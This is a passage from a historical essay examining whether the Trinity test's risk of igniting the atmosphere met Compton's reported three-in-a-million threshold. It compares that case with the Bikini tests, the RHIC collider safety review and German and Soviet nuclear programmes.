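For Trinity, 1 in 100 seems much too high, because most mistakes in the reasoning would have been harmless. If the physicists had been wrong about the nitrogen cross section by a factor of ten, for example, the bomb would still have been far too small to ignite the air, since it was millions of times too small to begin with. For the world to end, they would have had to be wrong about something fundamental, and in the dangerous direction. With 1 in 1,000 instead, the result is one in a million, which is below the threshold. Nobody can measure which number is right, so the formula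 cannot establish whether Trinity met Compton's standard.

*Probing the Improbable* also contains a doubtful example of its own. Ord and colleagues attribute the excess yield of the Castle Bravo test to the neglect of lithium-7, but later recalculations at Los Alamos and Livermore did not support that explanation. Ord and colleagues do anticipate that their argument might be wrong. They write that even if it had a 90 per cent chance of being badly flawed, a reader of the study that gave one in a billion should still put the probability at about one in ten million. Applying the same discount to the Trinity example reduces 1 in 100,000 to one in a million, again below the threshold.

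Another objection is that a flaw in the argument might mean the true risk is lower than estimated. This can happen when the estimate is moderate, but an estimate of zero, if wrong, can only be too low. The same holds for the tiny figures that physicists sometimes quote. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on safety at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

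Ord and colleagues argue that the formula doesn't forbid every action, even though no argument is ever certain. Their example is dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but with no plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. The same reasoning doesn't apply to Trinity, because Teller had proposed a mechanism that only applied if the bomb went off.

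A better answer for Trinity is that further arguments can reduce the uncertainty. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of ignition in that case is 1 in 100, the risk falls to one in 100 million. In 1946, Bethe offered a second argument based on stars, which contain the same elements as air and water at higher temperatures than a bomb would produce around it. He argued that if those elements reacted readily, the stars would already have used them up. He admitted that this was only supplementary evidence because the temperatures inside stars also came from theory.

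Teller asked for another check in 1951, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb. According to a comment by Wellerstein that Horgan reprints, the physicist Gregory Breit and his group worked through the problem again from first principles. They found some better approaches than LA-602's but reached essentially the same conclusion. Each new check helps, though less than the simple multiplication suggests, because all these physicists relied on the same theory of tunnelling, and a mistake in it would have affected them all.

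Invented inputs may still be better than none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares the risks of AI with the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, argues that risk managers often have to extract imprecise and contested probabilities from expert judgement, and that they cannot avoid this when doing nothing is also a choice. The Trinity example shows how sure the physicists would have needed to be of their argument to claim a risk as low as three in a million, though it doesn't give a trustworthy estimate of the risk. If a flaw in the argument meant a 1 in 100 chance of ignition, they could have accepted at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of such a flaw.

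### What three in a million would mean

About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, Compton's supposed threshold, meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Ord and colleagues argue that a risk is at least as bad as the certain loss of the expected number of lives, whether the person judging it is risk-neutral or risk-averse. On this view, anyone who accepted the threshold should have been willing to run the test even if it were certain to kill about 7,000 people.

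The changes in the number therefore matter. One in three million corresponds to about 770 expected deaths, and 3 in 100,000 to about 69,000. Ord and colleagues use an illustrative limit of 1,000 expected deaths when they discuss the Large Hadron Collider. In 1945 that limit would have required a risk below 1 in 2.3 million, about seven times stricter than the threshold in Buck's article.

The figure of 7,000 deaths is an average over two possible outcomes, one in which the atmosphere doesn't ignite and nobody dies from ignition, and one in which it does and everybody dies. A country can recover from losing 7,000 people, but humanity could not recover from the second outcome. Ord and colleagues suggest that the loss of all future generations may be worse than the deaths themselves. Nearly all of the more than 8 billion people now alive were born after Trinity. Philosophers disagree about whether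 people who never come into existence have lost anything, but if these 8 billion count equally with the people alive in 1945, the expected loss at Compton's threshold rises to about 31,000 lives. Even without counting anyone yet to be born, he would have had to lower the threshold to about 1 in 1.5 million to bring the expected loss back to 7,000.

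## Did the race with Germany change how much risk was accepted?

Arthur Compton recalled thinking, when Oppenheimer told him of the danger in 1942, that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Ord (2022) quotes the remark in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. Taken literally, it rules out any chance of ignition, even if stopping the project means that Hitler wins. But Pearl Buck attributed to Compton a threshold of three in a million, which allows a small chance.

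The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, takes the number seriously. Compton lived for three years after Buck's article appeared, and Kent knows of no attempt by him to correct it, although it showed him gambling with the future of humanity. Kent infers that Compton did give the figure. When Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, Bethe, who thought the number meant nothing, replied through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Both may be right, because a number that someone makes up can still show roughly how much risk he finds tolerable, though it doesn't show that Compton applied it in 1942.

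### Weighing ignition against a Nazi victory

A simple model shows how far apart the rule and the threshold are. Suppose that stopping the project removes any chance of ignition but makes a Nazi victory more likely. Let p be the chance that the bomb ignites the air, d the amount by which having the bomb cuts the chance of a Nazi victory, and b the badness of that victory as a fraction of the badness of extinction. Going ahead adds an expected harm of p and removes an expected harm of d × b. For small values of p, it is therefore worthwhile if

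p < d × b

Someone in 1942 might believe that an American bomb would cut the chance of a Nazi victory from 30 to 10 per cent, and that such a victory would be a tenth as bad as extinction. A colleague might think Germany will probably lose anyway, so that the bomb would lower the chance of a Nazi victory by only one percentage point. The colleague might also count all the future generations that extinction would prevent, and so consider a Nazi victory only one hundred-thousandth as bad as extinction.

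| | Fears a German victory | Expects Germany to lose and counts future generations |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of a Nazi victory (d) | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Badness relative to extinction (b) | 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| Highest acceptable chance of ignition (d × b) | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10 million |

These limits differ by a factor of 200,000, and three in a million lies between them. Most of the gap comes from b, a moral judgement that physicists were no better qualified to make than anyone else.

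By the same formula, if Compton thought the bomb would cut the chance of a Nazi victory by ten percentage points, a threshold of three in a million implies that he considered extinction about 33,000 times as bad as that victory. Taken literally, his rule sets b at zero, so even a certain Nazi victory would not justify the smallest chance of extinction.

In this model, a more frightening enemy means a larger d, which raises the acceptable risk even when everyone is careful. Accepting more risk in 1942 than in peacetime was therefore not a mistake in itself, but it would have been a mistake to check the danger less carefully because of the hurry, or to keep the same risk limit once the enemy was no longer frightening.

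The model leaves out the possibility that Germany would explode a bomb of its own. Ord points out that if Teller had been right, a secret German programme could have caused the disaster just as well as an American one. If g is the chance that Germany would have exploded a bomb anyway, stopping the American project avoids only part of the danger, and the condition becomes

p < d × b / (1 − g)

With g at 0.9, the acceptable chance of ignition is ten times higher, or 1 in 5 for the person who feared a German victory.

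Compton had reason to think a German bomb was likely. On 22 June 1942, not long before Oppenheimer's visit, he warned Vannevar Bush that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they should be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence to support this and was assuming that German physicists were as capable as his own colleagues. The warning also helped him argue for faster work. But if he believed it, accepting Nazi slavery rather than building the bomb would have done little to protect mankind, since a German bomb would have carried the same risk of igniting the atmosphere. His rule makes sense only if giving up the bomb would also have kept the Germans from exploding one.

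### What the race changed

The race had its clearest effect on whether anyone ran the risk in 1945. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, the historian Mark Walker concludes that without the threat of a German bomb there would have been no atomic bomb in the summer of 1945. He finds it difficult to imagine the United States putting so much money and labour into such a futuristic weapon without the German uranium project and credible reports of it. Nobody can test this claim, but the timing fits, because American fears peaked in mid-1942, just as the project moved from research to production. A slower project might have reached its first test years later, perhaps after physicists had measured the cross section for nitrogen.

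It is harder to show that urgency lowered the standard of safety. Even someone who followed Compton's rule strictly could have continued the work in 1942 while theorists were still checking Teller's idea, provided that a bad answer would still have stopped the test. Building factories and purifying uranium could not ignite the air, and the first nuclear explosion, the only step that might, was three years away.

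Cancelling the work became harder to imagine as the project grew. In March 1944, Los Alamos set up a group to prepare a field test, according to a draft report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The group's plans included measuring the blast, ground shock and radiation. Apart from Compton's recollections, the story contains no stated rule for how great the danger of ignition had to be to justify stopping.

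Secrecy probably harmed the checking more than haste did. Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's concern seriously and having some of the best people in the field examine it, but he thinks they did so in poor conditions. Nobody outside the project could review the calculations, although even an ordinary academic paper gets outside review. The people inside also wanted the bomb for their country, which made them vulnerable to motivated thinking.

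Ord suggests two things the project could have done without giving up secrecy. It could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining chance of ignition was too much. It could also have asked another team of atomic scientists to work on the problem independently and see whether they found the same reasons for confidence. Ord cites the Castle Bravo test and its lithium-7 explanation in support of his argument. Later recalculations did not support that explanation, but both suggestions are sensible without it.

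When Gregory Breit's group rechecked the problem in 1951, it did much what Ord's second team would have done. A few theorists could have done the same work in 1943 or 1944 without delaying any factory, so urgency is a poor excuse for not having a second team. But the race was partly responsible for the secrecy that limited who could have served on one.

Measuring the nitrogen cross section would have taken much more time and effort. In the early 1950s, the Oak Ridge team needed well over a year to build its equipment and get a result. During the war, this work would have taken people and machines away from the bomb, or delayed the test if anyone had insisted on having the figure first. Safety and speed could have conflicted here, but there is no record of anyone proposing to wait.

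The strongest reason to doubt that the race loosened standards is that the reassurance came early and took little work. Bethe disbelieved the idea at once, and Konopinski's later work occupied one or two theorists in a project of nearly 130,000 people. The leaders never had to choose between being more certain of safety and building the bomb sooner. We can therefore infer little from their behaviour about what they would have done if the calculation had shown a serious risk, or had remained unclear until 1945.

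The reassurance did not convince everyone at the test. Emilio Segrè, a nuclear physicist who had worked with Fermi in Rome and later won a Nobel Prize, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he was terrified the explosion would set the atmosphere on fire. His fear was a reaction to a few seconds of overwhelming light rather than a considered estimate of the risk. Conant, who was not a nuclear physicist, had the same thought, but Segrè could follow the argument that it wouldn't happen.

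### After the German threat faded

American officials gradually grew less worried about Germany over about a year and a half, while preparations for the test went on.

| Date | What officials concluded about a German bomb |
|---|---|
| End of 1943 | British intelligence decides that the German project is going nowhere and tells the Americans |
| January 1944 | Groves agrees that Germany is unlikely to use such a weapon, but will not treat this as final |
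| June 1944 | Stimson tells members of Congress that the United States *had been* in a serious race |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit concludes that Germany has no atomic bomb and is not likely to have one in a reasonable time |
| Spring 1945 | Allied teams seize German materials and scientists, which settles the question, and Germany surrenders in May |

Goudsmit was the scientific leader of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe to find out what German physicists had done. He reached his conclusion nearly eight months before Trinity, and Germany surrendered ten weeks before the test.

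By then, d and g had both fallen to zero in the model as far as Germany was concerned. The remaining benefit was a shorter war with Japan. Suppose the bomb was certain to save 230,000 lives by shortening that war, or one ten-thousandth of the world's population. Someone who counted only people then alive could accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of ignition, compared with the 1 in 50 that fear of a German victory had justified. Someone who gave future generations as much weight as in the earlier example could accept at most 1 in 100 million.

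The end of the German threat removed the reason that Compton and Oppenheimer had given for pressing on, though it did not make every risk unacceptable. Some leaders understood that the case for the bomb depended on who the enemy was. Bush told Roosevelt in June 1943 that their emphasis would shift if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, left once it was clear that there was no real race, and later said that his whole purpose in being there had ceased.

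No known document shows that anyone reopened the ignition question at this point. This is the best evidence, though not conclusive, that the race had a lasting effect. The physicists who had done the calculations thought they already had the answer, and they learned nothing new about nitrogen from Germany's surrender. If they believed the chance of ignition was practically zero, a stricter limit on risk would have made no difference. The omission matters more for people like Conant and Compton, who had to take the answer on trust. They had reason to ask for better evidence once there was less to gain from the bomb.

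Groves refused to dismiss a German bomb while any definite possibility of one remained, because the consequences would be so terrible. Applying the same reasoning to atmospheric ignition would have required a more thorough search for mistakes. He could fairly have argued that the cases differed, because spies might overlook a hidden factory, whereas the repulsion between nuclei was well-tested physics. But there is no evidence that he considered the two dangers together.

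### The Bikini tests

The next American nuclear tests, Operation Crossroads, allow a comparison because they took place without a wartime enemy. In July 1946, the United States exploded two bombs at Bikini Atoll against a fleet of surplus and captured warships, dropping one from the air on the 1st and setting off the other in shallow water on the 25th. According to American Heritage's *Big Bang at Bikini* (1996), many people feared the tests, especially the underwater one. David Bradley, an Army doctor who monitored radiation there, recalled people wondering whether a chain reaction in the water might make the whole Pacific disappear. Some groups called on the government to cancel the tests.

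In a letter to Bethe that spring, Percy Bridgman argued that even the best human mind lacks the imagination to foresee what may happen when people push far into new territory. He doubted that anyone could be sure of having thought of everything, though he didn't claim to have found an error in the physics. He also saw no benefit from the tests that would justify even a slight risk. In the model's terms, he thought d × b was close to zero.

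In March, Bethe published an article answering the public's fears. He explained that a bomb contains much more casing and machinery than explosive material, and that this inert matter absorbs heat. The surrounding air or water would therefore reach only about a million degrees, compared with 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star, where hydrogen burns far too slowly to explode. He also considered whether an unknown resonance might make some reaction much more likely, but wrote that even the strongest resonance physics allows would fall short of producing a chain reaction by many powers of ten.

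This was an improvement on 1945 because Bethe gave his reasons in public, before the tests, and in language that other physicists could dispute. He also said that a detailed study of an improved bomb's particular features would be "absolutely essential" before any test of it. But he gave the results of the calculations without the calculations themselves, and he had helped to design the weapon. His own objection to Crossroads was that the first two tests as planned would teach little and might mislead the public about what atomic bombs do to ships.

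The fuller report, LA-602, came too late for Crossroads. It is dated 14 August 1946, twenty days after the underwater explosion, and was secret in any case. Konopinski and his colleagues may have finished their calculations earlier, but the government did not wait for a complete written argument, even though no enemy was forcing it to hurry. A delay for a safety report was clearly possible, since Truman had already postponed the tests by six weeks that spring, officially so that members of Congress could attend.

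Crossroads also involved a real danger. The National WWII Museum's *Operation Crossroads* quotes a memorandum in which Henry Newson of Los Alamos warned that the water would become "a witch's brew". He expected enough plutonium near the surface to poison all the American armed forces at their wartime strength. The National Security Archive's documents on the planning of the tests include the same estimate. The underwater test went ahead anyway and contaminated the fleet. More than a month later, according to American Heritage, only nine of ninety-two ships were in serviceable condition, and crews could not wash the radioactive material off the others. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Operation Crossroads* (2025) calls the result a significant radiological disaster.

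Fear of Germany cannot explain why officials accepted that risk, because Crossroads was a peacetime programme. Rivalry between the services helps to explain it. The Army Air Forces wanted to show that ships were vulnerable to atomic bombs, and the Navy wanted to show that they were robust. The people running the programme also drew the wrong lesson from surviving it. American Heritage describes relief afterwards that the sea had not caught fire, which official secrecy about the contamination encouraged.

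### The Brookhaven collider

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven offers a cleaner comparison because it was built for pure science. It smashes gold nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. In 1999, shortly before it started up, letters and newspaper articles suggested that it might destroy the Earth. Four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, reviewed the question for the laboratory. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* considered black holes, a collapse of empty space into a different state, and "strangelets".

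A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing many strange quarks, which are heavier than the quarks in ordinary nuclei. One with a negative charge would attract nuclei, and it could absorb one, grow, attract another, and eventually consume the planet. As with ignition, the danger was a reaction that might sustain itself. Jaffe and colleagues listed four conditions that would all have to hold for this to happen, including that small strangelets were long-lived and that the collider could make them, and found each unlikely. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes a similar list by the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who wrote that if every condition held, "then there just might be a problem".

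The reviewers also had evidence from the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being hit by fast nuclei from space. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei had occurred there, compared with 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei expected over the collider's planned ten years of operation. But a strangelet made on the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, while one made by beams colliding head-on could be almost still. The strength of the evidence therefore depended on assumptions about particles that nobody had ever seen.

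Kent objected to how the reviewers described these results. Under the most cautious assumptions, the first version of their report showed only that the chance of catastrophe over ten years was below about 1 in 10,000, yet they wrote of "a comfortable margin of error". With 6 billion people alive, a chance of 1 in 10,000 means 600,000 expected deaths. That chance is also more than thirty times the threshold that Buck attributed to Compton, who had a stronger reason to accept risk because he thought he was trying to stop Hitler.

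A group that included the CERN physicist Alvaro de Rújula used the rate at which stars explode to obtain a much lower limit of 2 in 100 million over the same ten years. They concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year runs, and 50 million times 2 in 100 million is 1. Kent points out that their limit was consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth during that time.

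Even this tighter limit allows 120 expected deaths. Kent argues that nobody would have authorised the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not justify running it. De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Kent replied by pointing to British nuclear waste rules, which capped the chance of killing roughly five people at about one in a million per year. Applying the same standard to all of humanity gives a maximum acceptable risk of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, and counting future generations lowers it to about 10⁻²².

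These figures are upper limits, not estimates. Kent agrees that the true risk was zero if the accepted physics is correct. Jaffe and colleagues said they relied mainly on theory and treated the evidence from the Moon as supplementary, as Bethe had treated the stars in 1946. They also objected that no limit is possible if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics. That is a fair reply to a demand for certainty, but it doesn't justify calling 1 in 10,000 comfortable. After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed such descriptions, improved their limits by a factor of ten, and said they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable.

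Kent also answers the objection that he counted the possible harms of the experiment and ignored its benefits. He accepts that new knowledge might one day save many lives, but says the laboratory should then have argued that the benefits justified a risk, not that the risk was negligible. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN considered another defence, that a new risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction from an asteroid, which is roughly one in a billion per year. This resembles the wartime argument, because an existing danger makes a new one seem tolerable. But the American bomb was supposed to reduce the danger from Germany, and a collider does not reduce the danger from asteroids.

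### Did peacetime programmes do better?

Outsiders had more chance to find mistakes in peacetime, but nobody was any better at deciding how much risk to accept.

| | Trinity, 1945 | Bikini, 1946 | Brookhaven, 1999–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who raised the danger | Teller, inside the project | Bridgman and the public | Letter-writers and newspapers |
| Who answered | Physicists working on the bomb | Bethe, who had worked on the bomb | Physicists whom the laboratory consulted |
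| Could outsiders read the argument beforehand? | No | In outline | Yes |
| Limit on acceptable risk set beforehand | None known | None known | None |

If the race with Germany made the decision at Trinity worse, it did so most clearly by keeping physicists outside the project from checking the atmospheric ignition calculation. In 1945 they didn't know it existed. Kent, by contrast, could read the Brookhaven review, find the errors and get the reviewers to correct them within about a year.

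The Brookhaven reviewers' first description of their margin also shows that scientists can be casual about extinction even when they are not racing an enemy. Under the model, they should have been much stricter than Compton, because the collider was not preventing a catastrophe. Kent's explanation is that physicists and administrators are not experts in risk, and that institutions choose whom to consult. He wanted society to agree on acceptable limits before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and he wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

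Public criticism did not give anyone the power to stop the collider either. Kent believed the American government had authorised it partly on the basis of the original review, and he knew of no attempt to seek approval again after the reviewers changed their text. In April 2003, nearly three years after the first collisions, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected version.

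## What did rival programmes make of the same danger?

No known document shows that German or Soviet physicists made a calculation like the one in LA-602. Germany gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949, four years after Trinity. The best-known evidence that a rival government thought about a planetary accident is a few sentences by Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister.

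### Speer's question to Heisenberg

Speer (1970), in *Inside the Third Reich*, describes a meeting in Berlin at which physicists briefed him and three armaments chiefs on uranium research. It took place on 4 June 1942, around the time Oppenheimer was preparing his conference at Berkeley. The main speaker was Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist of the German project. When Speer asked about atomic bombs, Heisenberg replied that one could be built in theory, but that production would take at least two years even with full support.

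Speer also asked Heisenberg whether physicists could keep a successful fission reaction under control "with absolute certainty", or whether it might continue as a chain reaction. Speer writes that Heisenberg gave no final answer. According to Speer, Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the possibility that the Earth under his rule might turn into "a glowing star". Hitler sometimes joked that scientists might set the globe on fire one day, but he thought this was a long way off and that he would not live to see it.

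The story rests on Speer's memory of events nearly thirty years earlier. He reported to Hitler on 23 June 1942 and kept the report short because he knew Hitler's habit of pushing fantastic projects. Only one of the some 2,200 points in the records of their conferences concerns fission, and it is very brief. Speer doesn't say who told Hitler about the danger. Hitler also heard about nuclear research from his photographer, Heinrich Hoffmann, whose friend the postal minister was supporting nuclear work of his own.

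The passage also doesn't mention air, water or fusion. Speer's question fits an unstoppable fission reaction, either in a reactor or in the material around a bomb, and Heisenberg had already dealt with both cases in a talk to senior research officials on 26 February 1942. In *A Lecture on Bomb Physics*, he compares the neutrons in uranium to a population in which fission corresponds to marriage and capture by a nucleus to death. In natural uranium, deaths far outnumber births, so the population dies out. A chain reaction therefore can't spread through uranium ore, and still less through ordinary rock.

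He also told the officials that a reactor would regulate itself. As it warmed up, the neutrons would move faster, spend less time near each uranium nucleus and cause fewer fissions, until neutron production and absorption balanced. The historian David Cassidy, who introduces the translated lecture, calls this mistaken. Even so, Heisenberg was more reassuring in February than in Speer's account of June. He may have grown more cautious, since nobody had yet built a working reactor, or Speer may have misremembered the exchange.

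Hitler's image could also have come from popular science. Popp and de Klerk (2023), in *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)*, point out that the physicist Siegfried Flügge discussed at length in a June 1939 journal article whether uranium ore deposits might explode. They cannot, but a Berlin newspaper printed a simplified version two months later. The "glowing star" also resembles the new star in Aston's 1922 Nobel lecture. This doesn't prove where Hitler got the idea, but he could have got it even if no German physicist had studied whether the atmosphere could ignite.

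### Did Hitler decline a risk that the Americans took?

Daniel Ellsberg thinks Hitler decided against a bomb at least partly because of the danger of atmospheric ignition. In an interview with The Real News Network, he says that Heisenberg explained the danger to Speer, that Speer told Hitler, and that it was "a factor in Hitler's mind not to go ahead with it". The written introduction to the interview makes a stronger claim, that Hitler ended the German programme when he learned it could end life on Earth. In a later part of the interview, Ellsberg says Heisenberg estimated that ignition was possible. He also describes Heisenberg as a member of the Nazi party, but Popp and de Klerk say he was not.

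Speer's book supports only a small part of this. It shows that Hitler disliked the thought of a burning planet, but not that he made a decision because of it. The order of events also counts against Ellsberg. In December 1941, six months before Speer questioned Heisenberg, the head of research at Army Ordnance called a meeting about concentrating on weapons that could be ready within nine months. The Army then began handing the uranium project over to civilian bodies.

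Speer gave up on building an atomic bomb in the autumn of 1942 because the physicists told him it would take three or four years, by which time the war would be decided. He then approved work on a uranium "motor", a reactor that might drive submarines. If the government had mainly been worried about an uncontrollable chain reaction, the reactor would have been the obvious project to cancel.

Speer was sure that Hitler would have used atomic bombs against England without hesitating. This is consistent with the "glowing star" story, because a ruler who is happy to destroy another country still has a selfish reason not to destroy his own. But Hitler never had to decide whether to accept a small chance of ignition to get a bomb, because he was told that the bomb would come too late. His reaction therefore doesn't show whether he would have accepted less risk than the Americans did.

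### Why Germany had no bomb

Historians explain Germany's failure to build a bomb without citing fear of ignition, though they disagree about the physicists' efforts and motives. In a summary of his research for the Deutsches Museum, Walker writes that Germany seemed to need no powerful new weapons while it was winning. In late 1941 Army Ordnance concluded that uranium research could not affect the outcome of the war. The scientists then had to persuade officials that their work mattered, partly to avoid being sent to the front. Walker considers the German and American projects comparable until the summer of 1942. After that the Americans invested enormous sums, while wartime destruction made research in Germany difficult and sometimes impossible.

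Popp and de Klerk argue that the German physicists held back on purpose, giving up a possible success so that politicians would not take an interest in a bomb. The German project employed fewer than a hundred people and cost about a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project. It did no work on plutonium or on the physics of a bomb. Speer offered to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, which would have allowed the Germans to study plutonium. Heisenberg pleaded a lack of experience, although a German colleague had worked with cyclotrons in Berkeley and Paris. In 1940 the chemist Paul Harteck wanted all the available uranium for a reactor experiment. The experiment needed at least 12 tonnes, according to a recent calculation, but his colleagues sent him 185 kilograms.

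In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) add that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs if it had begun an aggressive programme by about mid-1940. In their view, Germany never started a bomb programme, so there was none to fail. They disagree sharply with Walker's suggestion that the scientists worked as hard as they could with the materials they had.

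What the Germans left undone is better established than why. Popp and de Klerk themselves describe a workforce scattered over 22 institutes, with little discussion and much mistrust between groups. Such a project could easily have neglected important experiments unintentionally. Even if the scientists did hold back on purpose, Popp and de Klerk's explanation is that they wanted to avoid a bomb programme under Hitler, not that they feared igniting the atmosphere.

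The German scientists' own conversations also suggest that they were not held back by fear that a bomb could destroy the world. In 1945 the British held ten of them at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. After hearing about Hiroshima, they discussed why Germany had no bomb. Walker reports several reasons they gave, including the huge effort required and Allied bombing of factories. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close colleague of Heisenberg, claimed that the physicists had not wanted to succeed "on principle". Erich Bagge, a younger physicist, told a colleague that this might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. The reasons Walker reports do not include a belief that the bomb could destroy the world, though that would have been a much better excuse than any of these.

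The Germans may never have reached the question. According to Popp and de Klerk, the Army's 1942 report shows that the project's scientists had not yet recognised that a bomb needs fast neutrons. Without knowing this, they would have struggled to estimate how hot a bomb would get. Heisenberg's February lecture deals only with fission, whereas Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the air because he was already trying to design a fusion bomb.

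### Soviet work on fusion

Soviet physicists studied fusion using methods that would have suited the ignition question very well. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the weapons physicist German Goncharov, traces the work to a September 1945 memo in which Yakov Frenkel suggested using the "billion-degree temperatures" of an atomic explosion to make helium from hydrogen. Frenkel had greatly overestimated the temperature and did not know that Soviet intelligence was already receiving reports about the American Super.

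In December 1945 Yakov Zeldovich presented a report on how an atomic bomb might set off a detonation in a cylinder of deuterium. From June 1946 he led a group of theorists who studied the idea in detail. They relied on what Goncharov calls nonequilibrium combustion, in which the fuel burns before matter and radiation reach the same temperature. LA-602 treats hot air in a similar way.

By November 1947 the group had concluded that a detonation could travel through an unbounded mass of pure deuterium fuel if certain follow-on reactions were likely enough, but nobody in the group knew how likely they were. In a compound of deuterium and lithium-7, a detonation could travel only if the main reaction's cross section were six times the measured value.

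Sakharov came even closer to the geometry of atmospheric ignition, in which a bomb is surrounded by air that could act as fuel. In January 1949 he analysed a steady detonation wave in alternating layers of uranium and heavy water. He wrote that the simplest way to start the wave would be to put an atomic bomb at the centre of a practically infinite sphere of these layers.

These calculations, however, were a first look at a weapon, not safety studies. Zeldovich's group ignored the spread of radiation and neutrons through the fuel, and Sakharov guessed some of his cross sections. Such shortcuts are reasonable at that stage, but anyone using the same work to declare the air safe would first have had to replace them with deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

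Goncharov's account of these years doesn't mention anyone calculating whether a bomb could ignite the air or the sea, and no Soviet counterpart to LA-602 seems to be publicly known. Soviet theorists may have settled the matter in an unrecorded conversation, as Bethe nearly did in 1942. They also had less reason to ask, because the Americans had already exploded several atomic bombs.

### The first mover's position

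The United States had set off eight nuclear bombs by the time the Soviet Union tested its first, a plutonium bomb with about the same yield as Trinity. The Soviet designers did not need to know the cross section of nitrogen to tell that their bomb would not ignite the air, because a very similar bomb had not ignited it. Ignition depends on fixed properties of air and of the bomb, so if one bomb does not ignite the air, similar bombs in similar surroundings will not either.

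The inherited result did not cover the underwater explosion at Bikini, where the hydrogen in the sea was much closer to the bomb, or much larger bombs. When the Soviet Union detonated a 50-megaton bomb in 1961, with more than three times the yield of Castle Bravo, its designers were the first to test one that large. Anyone still worried about very large explosions had to rely on Soviet judgement, just as the Soviet population had unknowingly relied on American judgement in 1945.

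With most dangerous technologies, a country can protect itself by letting a rival go first. If a new aircraft crashes, the rival loses its pilot and everyone else learns from the accident. When a test could kill everyone, a country that waits can still learn from a safe result, but waiting does not protect it if the test goes wrong.

### A Soviet warning about a different danger

Soviet scientists did reach their own judgement about another risk to the whole species. In March 1954, shortly after Castle Bravo, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet nuclear programme, and several colleagues drafted an article on the dangers of nuclear war. They warned that exploding around a hundred hydrogen bombs could make life impossible over the whole globe by releasing radioactive material. The historian David Holloway describes the article in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994).

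Their estimate was probably too pessimistic. Later atmospheric tests released more than 400 megatons in total without coming close to that result, although they were spread over many years and mostly took place far from cities. In a rough American estimate of 1947, Reines had also put the number of bombs needed vastly higher, though he was considering much smaller bombs. But fallout, unlike ignition, was a danger physicists knew to be real. They were unsure how much of it people and plants could survive.

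If ignition had been possible, one government might have caused it with a single test that it believed was safe. Kurchatov's catastrophe required a war in which leaders fired many bombs, so each side could reduce that danger by avoiding such a war, even if neither trusted the other's scientists.

The minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear programme sent the draft warning to Georgy Malenkov, the head of government, and to Nikita Khrushchev and Vyacheslav Molotov. No record shows that the ignition question ever reached an American president. That March, Malenkov had said publicly that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation, but he soon retreated under pressure from his colleagues. The article remained unpublished, so American leaders could not learn from it that their rivals' best scientists feared the same kind of war.

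### Why nobody compared estimates

Before the war, physicists in different countries learned about fission from the same journals. Popp and de Klerk write that the German government stopped open publication in the autumn of 1939, and that American scientists agreed among themselves to delay theirs in mid-1940. One of the last American papers, by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, reached Berlin that summer and showed German physicists that a new element, later named plutonium, could be a nuclear explosive. Open publication had ended by the time Teller raised the possibility that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere.

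In September 1941 Heisenberg visited his old teacher Niels Bohr in occupied Copenhagen. Heisenberg and Weizsäcker later claimed that they had wanted Bohr to help persuade physicists everywhere not to build atomic bombs. Walker thinks Heisenberg was trying to find out how far the Americans had got, because he feared American bombs falling on Germany. Plokhy, in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*, likewise writes that nobody in Germany worried more than Heisenberg about the Americans building the bomb first. Whatever Heisenberg intended, Bohr had little reason to trust a visitor from the country occupying Denmark.

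Bohr received another such visitor in November 1945, after his return from the United States. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, had sent the physicist Yakov Terletskii to question him. When Terletskii asked about the rumoured superbomb, Bohr replied that he believed a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". According to Goncharov, this did little to convince the leaders of the Soviet project, who correctly suspected that the Americans were working on a superbomb.

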